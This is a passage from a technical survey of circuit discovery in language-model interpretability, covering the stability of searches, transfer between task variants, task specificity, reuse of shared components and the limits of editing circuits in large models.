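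When the full model is nearly always right, as GPT-2 small is on IOI, unrelated errors in two circuits are weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Most of a circuit's errors then come from what the search left out, so two circuits could share the main route to the answer but fail on different prompts because they omit different minor edges. Equal accuracy doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, so the strongest evidence in the copying study is the shared set of edges and the swaps between bands.

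The studies also compared circuits of very different quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every copying circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. In Mahale's study, the circuits' accuracies started at about 51%, close to guessing between two names, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. A comparison cannot find a shared function in circuits that cannot do the task.

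Finally, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed for each model and changed only the words. Mahale also changed the ablation and the metric, which can change what a circuit is meant to explain. The copying study suggests that this matters. Its EAP-IG circuits recovered at most about 15% of the model's accuracy in models above 70 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

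The best reading of both studies is that when a good search runs with fixed settings, new prompts mostly change which of several workable edges it keeps. Changing the settings can produce circuits that behave differently. Nobody has tested this directly by running Mahale's grid on the copying task, or by repeating the transfer tests on only the IOI circuits that perform well.

### Keeping the edges that recur

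To identify stable edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times on fresh samples and keeping the edges found in at least two runs. For models with a billion parameters or more, they recommend at least five runs. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, so a single run is a poor guide to which edges are stable.

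Keeping only the edges that appear in every run can break the circuit. If either of two edges can carry a signal and each run keeps only one of them, this rule may discard both. A majority vote also discards all the alternatives if the runs are spread evenly over three or more. The final set of edges therefore needs its own edge-level test as a circuit.

Other methods repeat the search as part of the method. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by the share of configurations in which it appears. Unlike the copying study, it found that keeping only edges present in every configuration worked well, with scores within 2% of the best single configuration on every prompt. Those scores measure influence within the graph, not how the circuit performs when run alone. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if its probability of selection over resampled data passes a threshold, and otherwise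 abstains. This guarantees that the circuit will survive a limited number of changes to the dataset, though the tests used image classifiers.

In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This would take a lot of compute with ACDC, which used about 736 GPU-hours for the 75 copying circuits. It takes little compute with gradient methods that average scores over prompts, because one can save each prompt's edge scores once and recompute only the averages.

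A vote should include only runs with the same ablation and metric, since changing either may change the question being tested. Researchers should then report how much the conclusion changes between settings. Mahale proposes measuring this by the share of defensible specifications that lead to the most common conclusion. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the share was 41%, well below Mahale's most lenient requirement of 80%.

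## Whether a circuit holds on prompts it was not found on

Repeating a search on new sentences from the same templates shows whether a circuit is stable, but most people who use circuits also need them to hold on other kinds of sentences. If GPT-2 small relies on certain heads to complete "John gave an apple to", they expect it to rely on the same heads when the sentence mentions three people or calls them X and Y. Otherwise the circuit explains only how the model handles one sentence pattern, and an edit or monitor based on it may stop working when the wording changes. The inability of a search to show where its result stops applying is probably the most serious limit of circuit discovery.

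### Worst cases and altered prompts

The first doubts concerned prompts close to the original ones. In their adversarial evaluation, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined each of 1,000 clean prompts from the usual templates with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on all million pairs:

| Hand-found circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
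|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst Greater-Than pairs have a harmless explanation, which is that their two prompts call for very different predictions. For example, few endings are valid if the clean year ends in 94, but nearly all are if the corrupted year ends in 01. Even on the ten worst pairs, the circuit and the model had the same top answer. The docstring circuit did worse. Seven of its ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, for a function with an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" although the clean prompt did not contain it. Components outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence which argument name the model predicts.

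This test was harsher than the one used to find the circuits. The original corrupted IOI sentences differ from the clean ones only in their names, while here the object and the place could differ too, which may explain some of the divergence. But the IOI sentences used only eight objects, so a wider range might well have exposed more failures.

One can find bad cases with far fewer than a million pairs. If one draws 59 independent pairs, the chance that all of them fall below the true 95th percentile is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. So with 95% probability, the worst of the 59 is at least as bad as 95% of all possible pairs. The same reasoning gives 299 pairs for the 99th percentile. This guarantee covers only the kind of prompt sampled.

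In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on prompts that differed more from the originals. They altered the sentences so that the published algorithm should fail, for example by repeating both names, but the circuit still did surprisingly well. GPT-2 small reused all of the circuit's components and added only some input connections. In this case, the components kept working on prompts that the published algorithm does not explain.

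Friedman and colleagues found a more general problem in 2023. They trained small transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data, but less well on data that required systematic generalisation. Either version could generalise where the other failed. A circuit is also a simplified version of a model, so we should expect the same problem.

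### The transfer test

Rai and colleagues developed a direct test of whether a circuit carries over. They divide a task into variants that ask for the same thing in different forms, then find a circuit $C_i$ on variant $i$ and another, $C_j$, on variant $j$. They score both circuits on new prompts from variant $j$ and calculate the shortfall of the transferred one:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

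where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts. The comparison with $C_j$ matters because some variants are harder for any circuit of a given size. If a circuit scores 0.9 on its own variant and 0.6 on another, where the native circuit also scores 0.6, the drop says nothing against transfer.

Scores also vary with the test prompts. To measure this variation, Rai and colleagues resample a variant's 200 test prompts twice, score the variant's own circuit on both samples, and repeat this 2,000 times. They take the 95th percentile of the absolute difference between the two scores as the variant's noise floor, and count a transfer as a failure if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056.

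They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In addition to IOI, these were simple addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the prompt says which item is in which box and then asks about one box. Two variants in a pair differ in one respect, such as the number of people, the order of the names, or whether the people have names or letters. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do, which gave 136 pairs:

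| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In more than two-thirds of pairs, at least one circuit, tested on a slightly different form of the same task, did significantly worse than the circuit found on that form. The most striking case is entity binding in Qwen, with eight items in eight boxes. On prompts that ask about the eighth item, the circuit for that position scored 0.93, while the circuit for the first position scored 0.27. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on first-position prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) Transfer weakened with distance along the list. In the other direction, the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 on first-position prompts, well above the full model.

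### What the failures are evidence of

Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way transfer means either that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. It may also mean that one of the circuits is bad. In Qwen, the circuit for three-item lists scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. It failed on all six other list lengths, scoring between 0.40 and 0.82 where the circuits found on those lengths scored 0.73 to 1.11. Those six circuits all passed on three-item lists because they scored well above 0.41. This one weak circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs. The circuit for the fifth of eight positions shows much the same pattern.

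A difference in size can also cause one-way transfer. In the copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rarer words did up to 20 percentage points better on common words than common-word circuits did on rarer words, most likely because the rare-word circuits had more edges.

Of the 136 pairs, 98 compare list lengths or positions in a single task, entity binding, in two models, and each circuit appears in several pairs. So 43 out of 136 is not a good estimate of how often circuits transfer in general.

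Another limitation is that the test counts only shortfalls. Qwen's circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, almost twice the model's own effect, and this counts as a successful transfer. In one of the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, the eighth-position circuit scored 0.96 on prompts about the third item, and the native circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to 1, the model's own effect.

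Three more of the seven pairs exceed the noise floor by 0.02 or less in one direction. That is a thin margin, because the floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation in the search. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, and Rai and colleagues don't report how much the scores of such circuits differ.

That leaves three pairs with clear failures in both directions:

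| Model and pair | Shortfalls |
|---|---|
| Llama, first and eighth item | 0.39 and 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small, names and letters in IOI | 0.27 and 0.13 |
| Llama, names and letters in IOI | 0.14 and 0.10 |

These results are good evidence that neither circuit is enough for both variants. But even here the transferred circuits kept scores of 0.52 to 0.79, so the two circuits probably share much of the mechanism. I would therefore take "often fails to transfer" to mean that circuits lose accuracy on new forms of a task much more often than they turn out to be useless.

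### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

To test their warning that one faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two different tasks in equal parts and ran one search on the mixture. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the results were:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
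| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, yet the mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them on its own task. A researcher who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. The mixed circuit's edges reveal them, but only to someone who already has the two separate circuits for comparison. Of those edges, 28% were in both circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

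These shares also show that many of the edges in a 5% circuit can be replaced without lowering its score. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed one kept only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matched that circuit's score. In Llama, 5% of the graph is tens of thousands of edges, which is more than enough to include a second mechanism.

Mixing tasks is sometimes noticeable. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. However, exact patching in GPT-2 small, on a mixture of IOI and sequence completion, produced a circuit that worked on both tasks.

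A circuit found on a mixture of prompts can perform well on a task that makes up less than half of the mixture. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a dedicated IOI circuit when IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%. The mixed circuit could still omit a mechanism that the model uses for a small minority of prompts, and the average score would barely drop.

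### Templates and overlap

Wording alone can change which edges a search returns. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written in various templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than prompts, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M.

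Search noise can't easily explain this, since it would have lowered the overlap within the groups too. But as in the copying study, low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues' results support this. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of just 0.36, yet on each kind of sum the two circuits scored exactly the same. In Qwen, the circuits for the fourth and eighth items had a higher overlap, 0.48, but neither transferred to the other's prompts. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.55 when only one did. Overlap was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs where neither transferred, but the measure varies too little to show whether the circuits in a given pair transfer.

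An overlap near zero is much more extreme than any of these figures, so it is reasonable to guess that the model uses separate mechanisms for the agreement templates. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would test this directly. In one case like this, Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the patch made the model favour singular verbs. Such failures therefore happen, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often.

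They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This goes further than the evidence, since the model may process all those templates in only a few ways, and their own agreement data had two main groups.

A model trained to have few connections might have to reuse one circuit for every template. Gao and colleagues describe the circuits in their weight-sparse models as "global rather than datapoint dependent". But when Wu and colleagues examined these models on two coding tasks, closing a quotation and choosing between "else" and "elif", different templates still gave different circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for the two different tasks, which came to overlap about as much as those for different quotation templates. The sparser models may therefore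 simply have been using the same few neurons for more things. This comparison again measures only which edges the circuits share, so one of Gao and colleagues' circuits could still work across templates.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If averaging merges mechanisms, the obvious remedy is to separate the prompts first. Rai and colleagues' method for this, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
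2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method clusters prompts without using task or variant labels. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from a single task. The circuits found on these clusters worked on their own task and scored near zero on most other prompts, whereas circuits found on random groups of prompts worked about equally well on all prompts.

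Separating mechanisms within one task is harder. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters kept the two variants largely apart, but the circuits clearly explained different prompts in only four pairs, compared with two for random groups of the same size. For the remaining pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic rule produced a median of ten clusters where there were only two or three variants.

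Clusters can also separate prompts that the same circuit explains. In Llama, the method perfectly separated two-number sums from three-number sums, though the circuit found on either kind works on both. The clusters presumably reflected differences in the prompts that hardly matter to the answer. Rai and colleagues rightly present the clusters as hypotheses, and the transfer test is the natural way to check them.

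Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) go further in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tracing a circuit for every prompt before grouping anything. Their method, ACC++, starts at the components that directly raise the right answer's score. For each attention head it reaches, it splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions and calculates how much each earlier component contributes along them. It then removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to the token in question. The removed contributions become the circuit's edges, and tracing continues from the components that wrote them. ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of one.

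They built 3,000 IOI prompts from fifteen wordings, each with both orders of the names, and traced the ones that the model answered correctly. Prompts with similar circuits formed families, but what defined a family varied by model:

- In GPT-2 small, the main division was between sentences that name the subject first and those that name the indirect object first.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording, with little sign of a division by name order.
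- In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor gave a sharp division, and two prompts from the same template had circuits almost as different as two prompts picked at random.

Franco and colleagues summarise each family by the circuit that is, on average, most similar to the others in it. This is practical for GPT-2 small but much less so for Gemma, where the families are indistinct.

The families were clearest when each edge included the direction the signal travelled, and weaker when the comparison used only components or plain edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret this to mean that the same heads may be passing along different signals. They note that a name mover can receive quite different signals in different templates while still doing the same job.

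Rai and colleagues' transfer scores allow a rough check on whether the two GPT-2 families are separate mechanisms. With exact patching, the circuit found on subject-first sentences scored 0.93 on sentences that name the indirect object first, higher than the 0.87 scored by the circuit found on those sentences. The indirect-object-first circuit scored only 0.54 on subject-first sentences, where the subject-first circuit scored 0.94. The subject-first circuit therefore covers both orders, which would be surprising if the families were wholly separate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies define circuits differently.

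*Query Circuits* (2026) explains why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, rather than how it performs a task. This avoids merging mechanisms across prompts, but it provides no evidence about other prompts. SCA instead averages over paraphrases, so it risks merging mechanisms that differ by wording.

### Keeping token positions apart

Some differences between prompts come from token position. An ordinary search gives each edge one score for all token positions, so an edge that contributes +1 at one token and −1 at another can score 0. It also keeps or removes the edge at every position at once. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* scores each edge separately at each position.

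This is easy when all prompts have the same length and structure. For other datasets, the method uses a schema, a set of labels for parts that play the same role across prompts, such as "first name" or "second mention of the subject". A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt. The resulting circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignored position.

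A circuit can be more faithful on the original dataset without transferring better, and a schema could even make transfer harder. A schema written for the Mary and John sentence has no label for an extra sentence about Mary talking on the phone, a variant that Rai and colleagues tested. But a label such as "the item in question" could apply wherever that item appears in a list. Searching with such labels might show whether the first and eighth items need different connections or the same connections at different positions.

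### Proving agreement over a region of inputs

All of these tests sample prompts, so an untested prompt can always turn out to be an exception. The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues avoid this by covering every input in a continuous region. If $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit, and $\alpha$ the fixed values that replace everything outside it, the requirement is

$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen input.}$$

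To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use a standard verification program to try to prove that the two outputs can never differ by more than $\delta$. A second version keeps the input fixed and lets the replacement values vary over everything the network could produce from a region of inputs. This addresses the objection that a faithfulness score depends on which corrupted prompt the researcher chose.

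This method is hard to move from image classifiers to language, and scale is only part of the reason. An image is still recognisable after a small change to every pixel, so a small region around it contains the cases one cares about. Words are separate points in embedding space, and a small region around "Mary" may contain no other word. A passive version of the sentence, or one with a third person, is far from the original. A certificate of this kind would therefore cover slight numerical changes but would not establish whether the circuit holds on new wordings.

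### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

A more ambitious use of internal analysis is to predict what a model will do on new data before running it. In 2025, Li and colleagues tried this with hundreds of small transformers trained on the same artificial classification task. The models behaved alike on inputs similar to their training data but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Attention patterns on the familiar inputs helped predict which rule a model would follow. Models with hierarchical attention patterns tended to generalise hierarchically, even when ablation showed that the rule did not depend on those patterns.

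A circuit search based on ablation would discard these attention patterns as irrelevant, even though they carried useful information about the model's behaviour on other inputs. The component that best predicts behaviour on new inputs may therefore not be part of the mechanism the model uses on the original ones.

Sun's study of circuit stability found that models generalise better when their circuits stay consistent across inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether circuits with different edges also worked differently. A change in the edges may therefore be a useful warning that a model will generalise badly, but finding out whether the mechanism has changed requires a transfer test.

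## Whether a circuit belongs to one task

A circuit can work on every form of its task and still reveal little about that task, because the model may need the same parts for everything. Without its embedding matrix, for example, GPT-2 small couldn't complete the Mary and John sentence or any other. Tests of faithfulness and necessity can't detect this problem, because a faithful circuit has to include any general-purpose parts the behaviour depends on, and necessity tests measure only the damage to one task. To find out whether a circuit is specific to its task, a researcher has to ablate it and test the model on a different task.

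### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani (2026) ran this test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly two to four billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every head and MLP block and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that lies in $S$:

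$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They then set the outputs of $S$ to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large part of a model does some harm, so they also ablated a random set of the same size from outside the circuit, intended to have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Finally, they tested each task with the other tasks' circuits ablated. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is ablated, the specificity gap for $A$ is

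$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

They repeated all of this with single MLP neurons as the units:

| Circuits | Reuse across prompts (median) | Necessity beyond the random control (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
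| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur from prompt to prompt. But with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but hardly recur across prompts. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

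Changing the scoring method also affected whole-component circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, measured over components instead of edges, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### What the circuits have in common

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and Li and Subramani did not examine what they do. The other three are attention heads. Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, much as an induction head does when it has nothing to match. Head 15.18 attends to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean expressions and the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and attends more to the answer labels in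 multiple-choice questions. The three heads all have general roles, which fits the circuits' lack of specificity.

The MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of them and no heads. Two random sets of 22 MLP blocks from this model would have an overlap of about 0.73. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical.

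The number of MLP blocks also weakens two of the comparisons. If a circuit contains nearly all the MLP blocks, no control outside it can have the same mix of components, so the necessity of 0.56 may largely mean that MLP blocks matter more than heads. Zeroing two dozen MLP blocks also probably ruins most of what a model can do, and if accuracy collapses whichever circuit one ablates, the specificity gap has to be close to zero. Smaller circuits provide a partial check. When each prompt's circuit contained the top 5% of components, the gaps were still small in most cases, but with the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

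Addition also stood out in another experiment. Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt of a task, and separated those shared by two tasks from those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components did about as much damage to other tasks as to their own, or more.

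An experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why small units recur so rarely. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. For IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own circuit lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The prompt circuits were at least four times as large, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, keeping only the features that recur across prompts can evidently discard the part of the computation the researcher wanted to explain.

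### Subtracting the damage to other tasks

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine necessity and specificity in one score. They call necessity "kill". If $M$ is the average logit difference, then

$$\text{kill}=\frac{M_{\text{full}}-M_{\text{circuit corrupted}}}{M_{\text{full}}-M_{\text{all heads corrupted}}},\qquad
\text{net}=\min(1,\text{kill})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\text{kill}_j),$$

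where $\text{kill}_j$ is the effect of corrupting the same heads on another task $j$. The cap at 1 means that a circuit earns nothing extra for doing more damage than corrupting every head. The floor at 0 stops an improvement on one task from cancelling damage to another. Suppose a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 on four others. The average damage is 0.8/4 = 0.2, so its net score is 0.7.

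The same fifteen pairs of tasks and models gave the average scores below, where damage is kill minus net:

| Method | Kill | Damage to other tasks | Net | Worst net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
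| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Ablating the heads that JuntaLearner and exact patching rank highest damages their own task almost four times as much as the others. EAP-IG is much less selective. On Qwen3-1.7B, its signed version matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top heads also recurred across tasks more often, with an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. Some of the overlap that Li and Subramani found may therefore come from EAP-IG.

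The larger difference between the studies is probably what they ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted at most 26 attention heads at a time and left every MLP block intact. Small sets of heads can be fairly specific to one task even if circuits that include most of the MLP blocks are not.

A net score also depends on which other tasks are included, and averaging over them can hide a serious failure. A circuit that completely destroys performance on one of four other tasks and leaves the rest alone loses only 0.25 from its score. Anyone who plans to act on a circuit should check the damage to each task separately.

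### Shared parts as reusable subroutines

A component that serves several tasks can still be informative. Training might produce components that a language model reuses across tasks, much as programmers write a function once and call it from many places. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argued for this reading in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task called Colored Objects, where a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

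The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 (78%) of the 32 heads that appear in either one. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late mover heads copy the answer. Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads in place of IOI's S-inhibition heads, and these pass on the identity of the object the question is about. The S-inhibition heads are also active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help.

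GPT-2 Medium picked the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong, and the negative mover directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Better evidence comes from the mover heads downstream, which attended less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled their contribution to the right answer, as the IOI circuit predicts.

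Li and Subramani fairly object that studies of this kind, including the one behind the 78%, do not separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues do point out that the published Greater-Than circuit shares almost no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so circuits don't always overlap. But even overlap above chance can mean little. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for heads whose ablation makes a model's answers resemble a particular type of aphasic speech, using one task about Cinderella and another about a sandwich. The two sets shared more heads than chance would predict, but ablating only the shared heads never produced the intended effect. Tasks may also share only the last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that when two tasks both end in "yes" or "no", the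 heads they share may process the answer and not the evidence for it.

Moving an intermediate result from one task to another is a much stronger test, because general damage to the model can't produce a specific predicted answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from months questions into addition prompts produced the predicted sum (or the sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

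Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2% of that block. The same neurons are used for sums, months, weekdays and hours. The patches used learned directions, which can be misleading, but the directions were trained on each task separately, so training did not directly reward the answers that appeared when patching between tasks. These neurons would be classed as unspecific in an ablation study, although they perform a well-defined operation.

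Circuits can also share a function without sharing many parts. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found separate neuron circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for seven cyclic tasks, such as weekdays, months and musical notes, with a median overlap of 0.122. They ran one task's prompts with a second task's circuit switched off, then filled in those neurons with activations from the second task. Activations from a prompt with the same shift, such as two steps forward, restored 0.65 more of the lost performance than activations from a prompt with a different shift.

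This wrong-shift control is useful because both patches come from the same neurons and the same source task. Some of the 0.65 may come from the wrong shift pushing the model towards a wrong answer, and the advantage over the average of three controls was only 0.25. Either way, the model's output on the target task depends on which operation the neurons carry out. The target task must also use neurons outside its own circuit, so low overlap does not prove that two tasks are independent.

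A model can contain both general and specialised parts. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SCA, searched GPT-2 small for attention heads and MLP matrices that matter across twelve tasks and found nine universal heads, all in layers 0 to 2. Restricting the residual stream to directions associated with these heads raised the logit difference on every task, by 0.86 to 4.51. Using directions from a set of late heads specific to IOI, mostly S-inhibition heads and name movers, raised it by 0.67 on IOI, but on the other tasks it rose only slightly or fell. Using directions from a random set of 22 components lowered it on eleven of the twelve tasks, so the universal heads' effect does not come from restricting the residual stream to arbitrary directions.

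### Editing or disabling a behaviour

Specificity matters most when someone wants to change a model by training one of its circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes a common procedure called locate-then-update, in which researchers find the circuit for a task, freeze every other component and train only the circuit. If the circuit consists mostly of MLP blocks that all tasks use, freezing the other components does not protect the model's behaviour on other tasks, because that behaviour also depends on the weights being trained.

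For the same reason, a large drop on the target task does not show that a researcher has found the right components to disable. The researcher should also test unrelated tasks and tasks with the same answer format, and compare the results with a random ablation of equal size. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers removed gender-related features from a classifier. Removing the same number of random features hardly changed the results, so the effect did not come from removing features in general. But most learned features are inactive on any given text, so random ones make a lenient control. Li and Subramani used a stricter control, drawing random features from those that had received a score on at least one training prompt.

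Switching off a shared subroutine affects every task that uses it. Ablating Llama's 28 addition neurons to stop it from calculating months would presumably also impair its addition. A better target would be whatever connects the subroutine to the unwanted behaviour, such as the later step that turns 14 into February. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to edits along single directions, which leave the rest of a component's output unchanged.

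Even a specific edit may leave some of the behaviour in place. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that no finite set of deterministic tests that only observe outputs can guarantee that an edit has removed a skill from a continuous region of inputs, because one can always build a network that keeps the skill in the gaps between tests. In their example, the skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, but a solver that analysed the weights found a narrow band where it survived. They also found three such cases among small networks they had trained in the ordinary way.

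The surviving regions in those three networks covered less than two millionths of the possible inputs. An ordinary user would almost never enter an input from one, but an attacker who searches for inputs that restore a dangerous skill might. Uddin and colleagues can prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another throughout a region. So far this works only in small networks and only for skills with an exact definition, which many harmful abilities lack.

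## Using circuit analysis on large models

Most of the circuits researchers have tested closely come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. The largest models today have trillions, and much of the behaviour people worry about unfolds over thousands of tokens. Compute is still an obstacle, although gradient methods have greatly reduced the amount needed. It is harder to work out what the located parts do, and harder still to turn a long stretch of behaviour into a question that a circuit search can answer.

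### What grows with the model

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small. Its graph has about 39.7 million edges, compared with 32,491 for GPT-2 small when drawn the same way, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Each run takes over 500 times as much arithmetic, so patching every edge once would take roughly 700,000 times as much compute as in GPT-2 small. The compute needed for gradient methods grows only in proportion to that of a single pass.

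ACDC is already much slower than EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters. *Query Circuits* reports that finding a circuit for a single IOI prompt takes about five hours on an A100 GPU with ACDC and less than ten seconds with EAP or EAP-IG.

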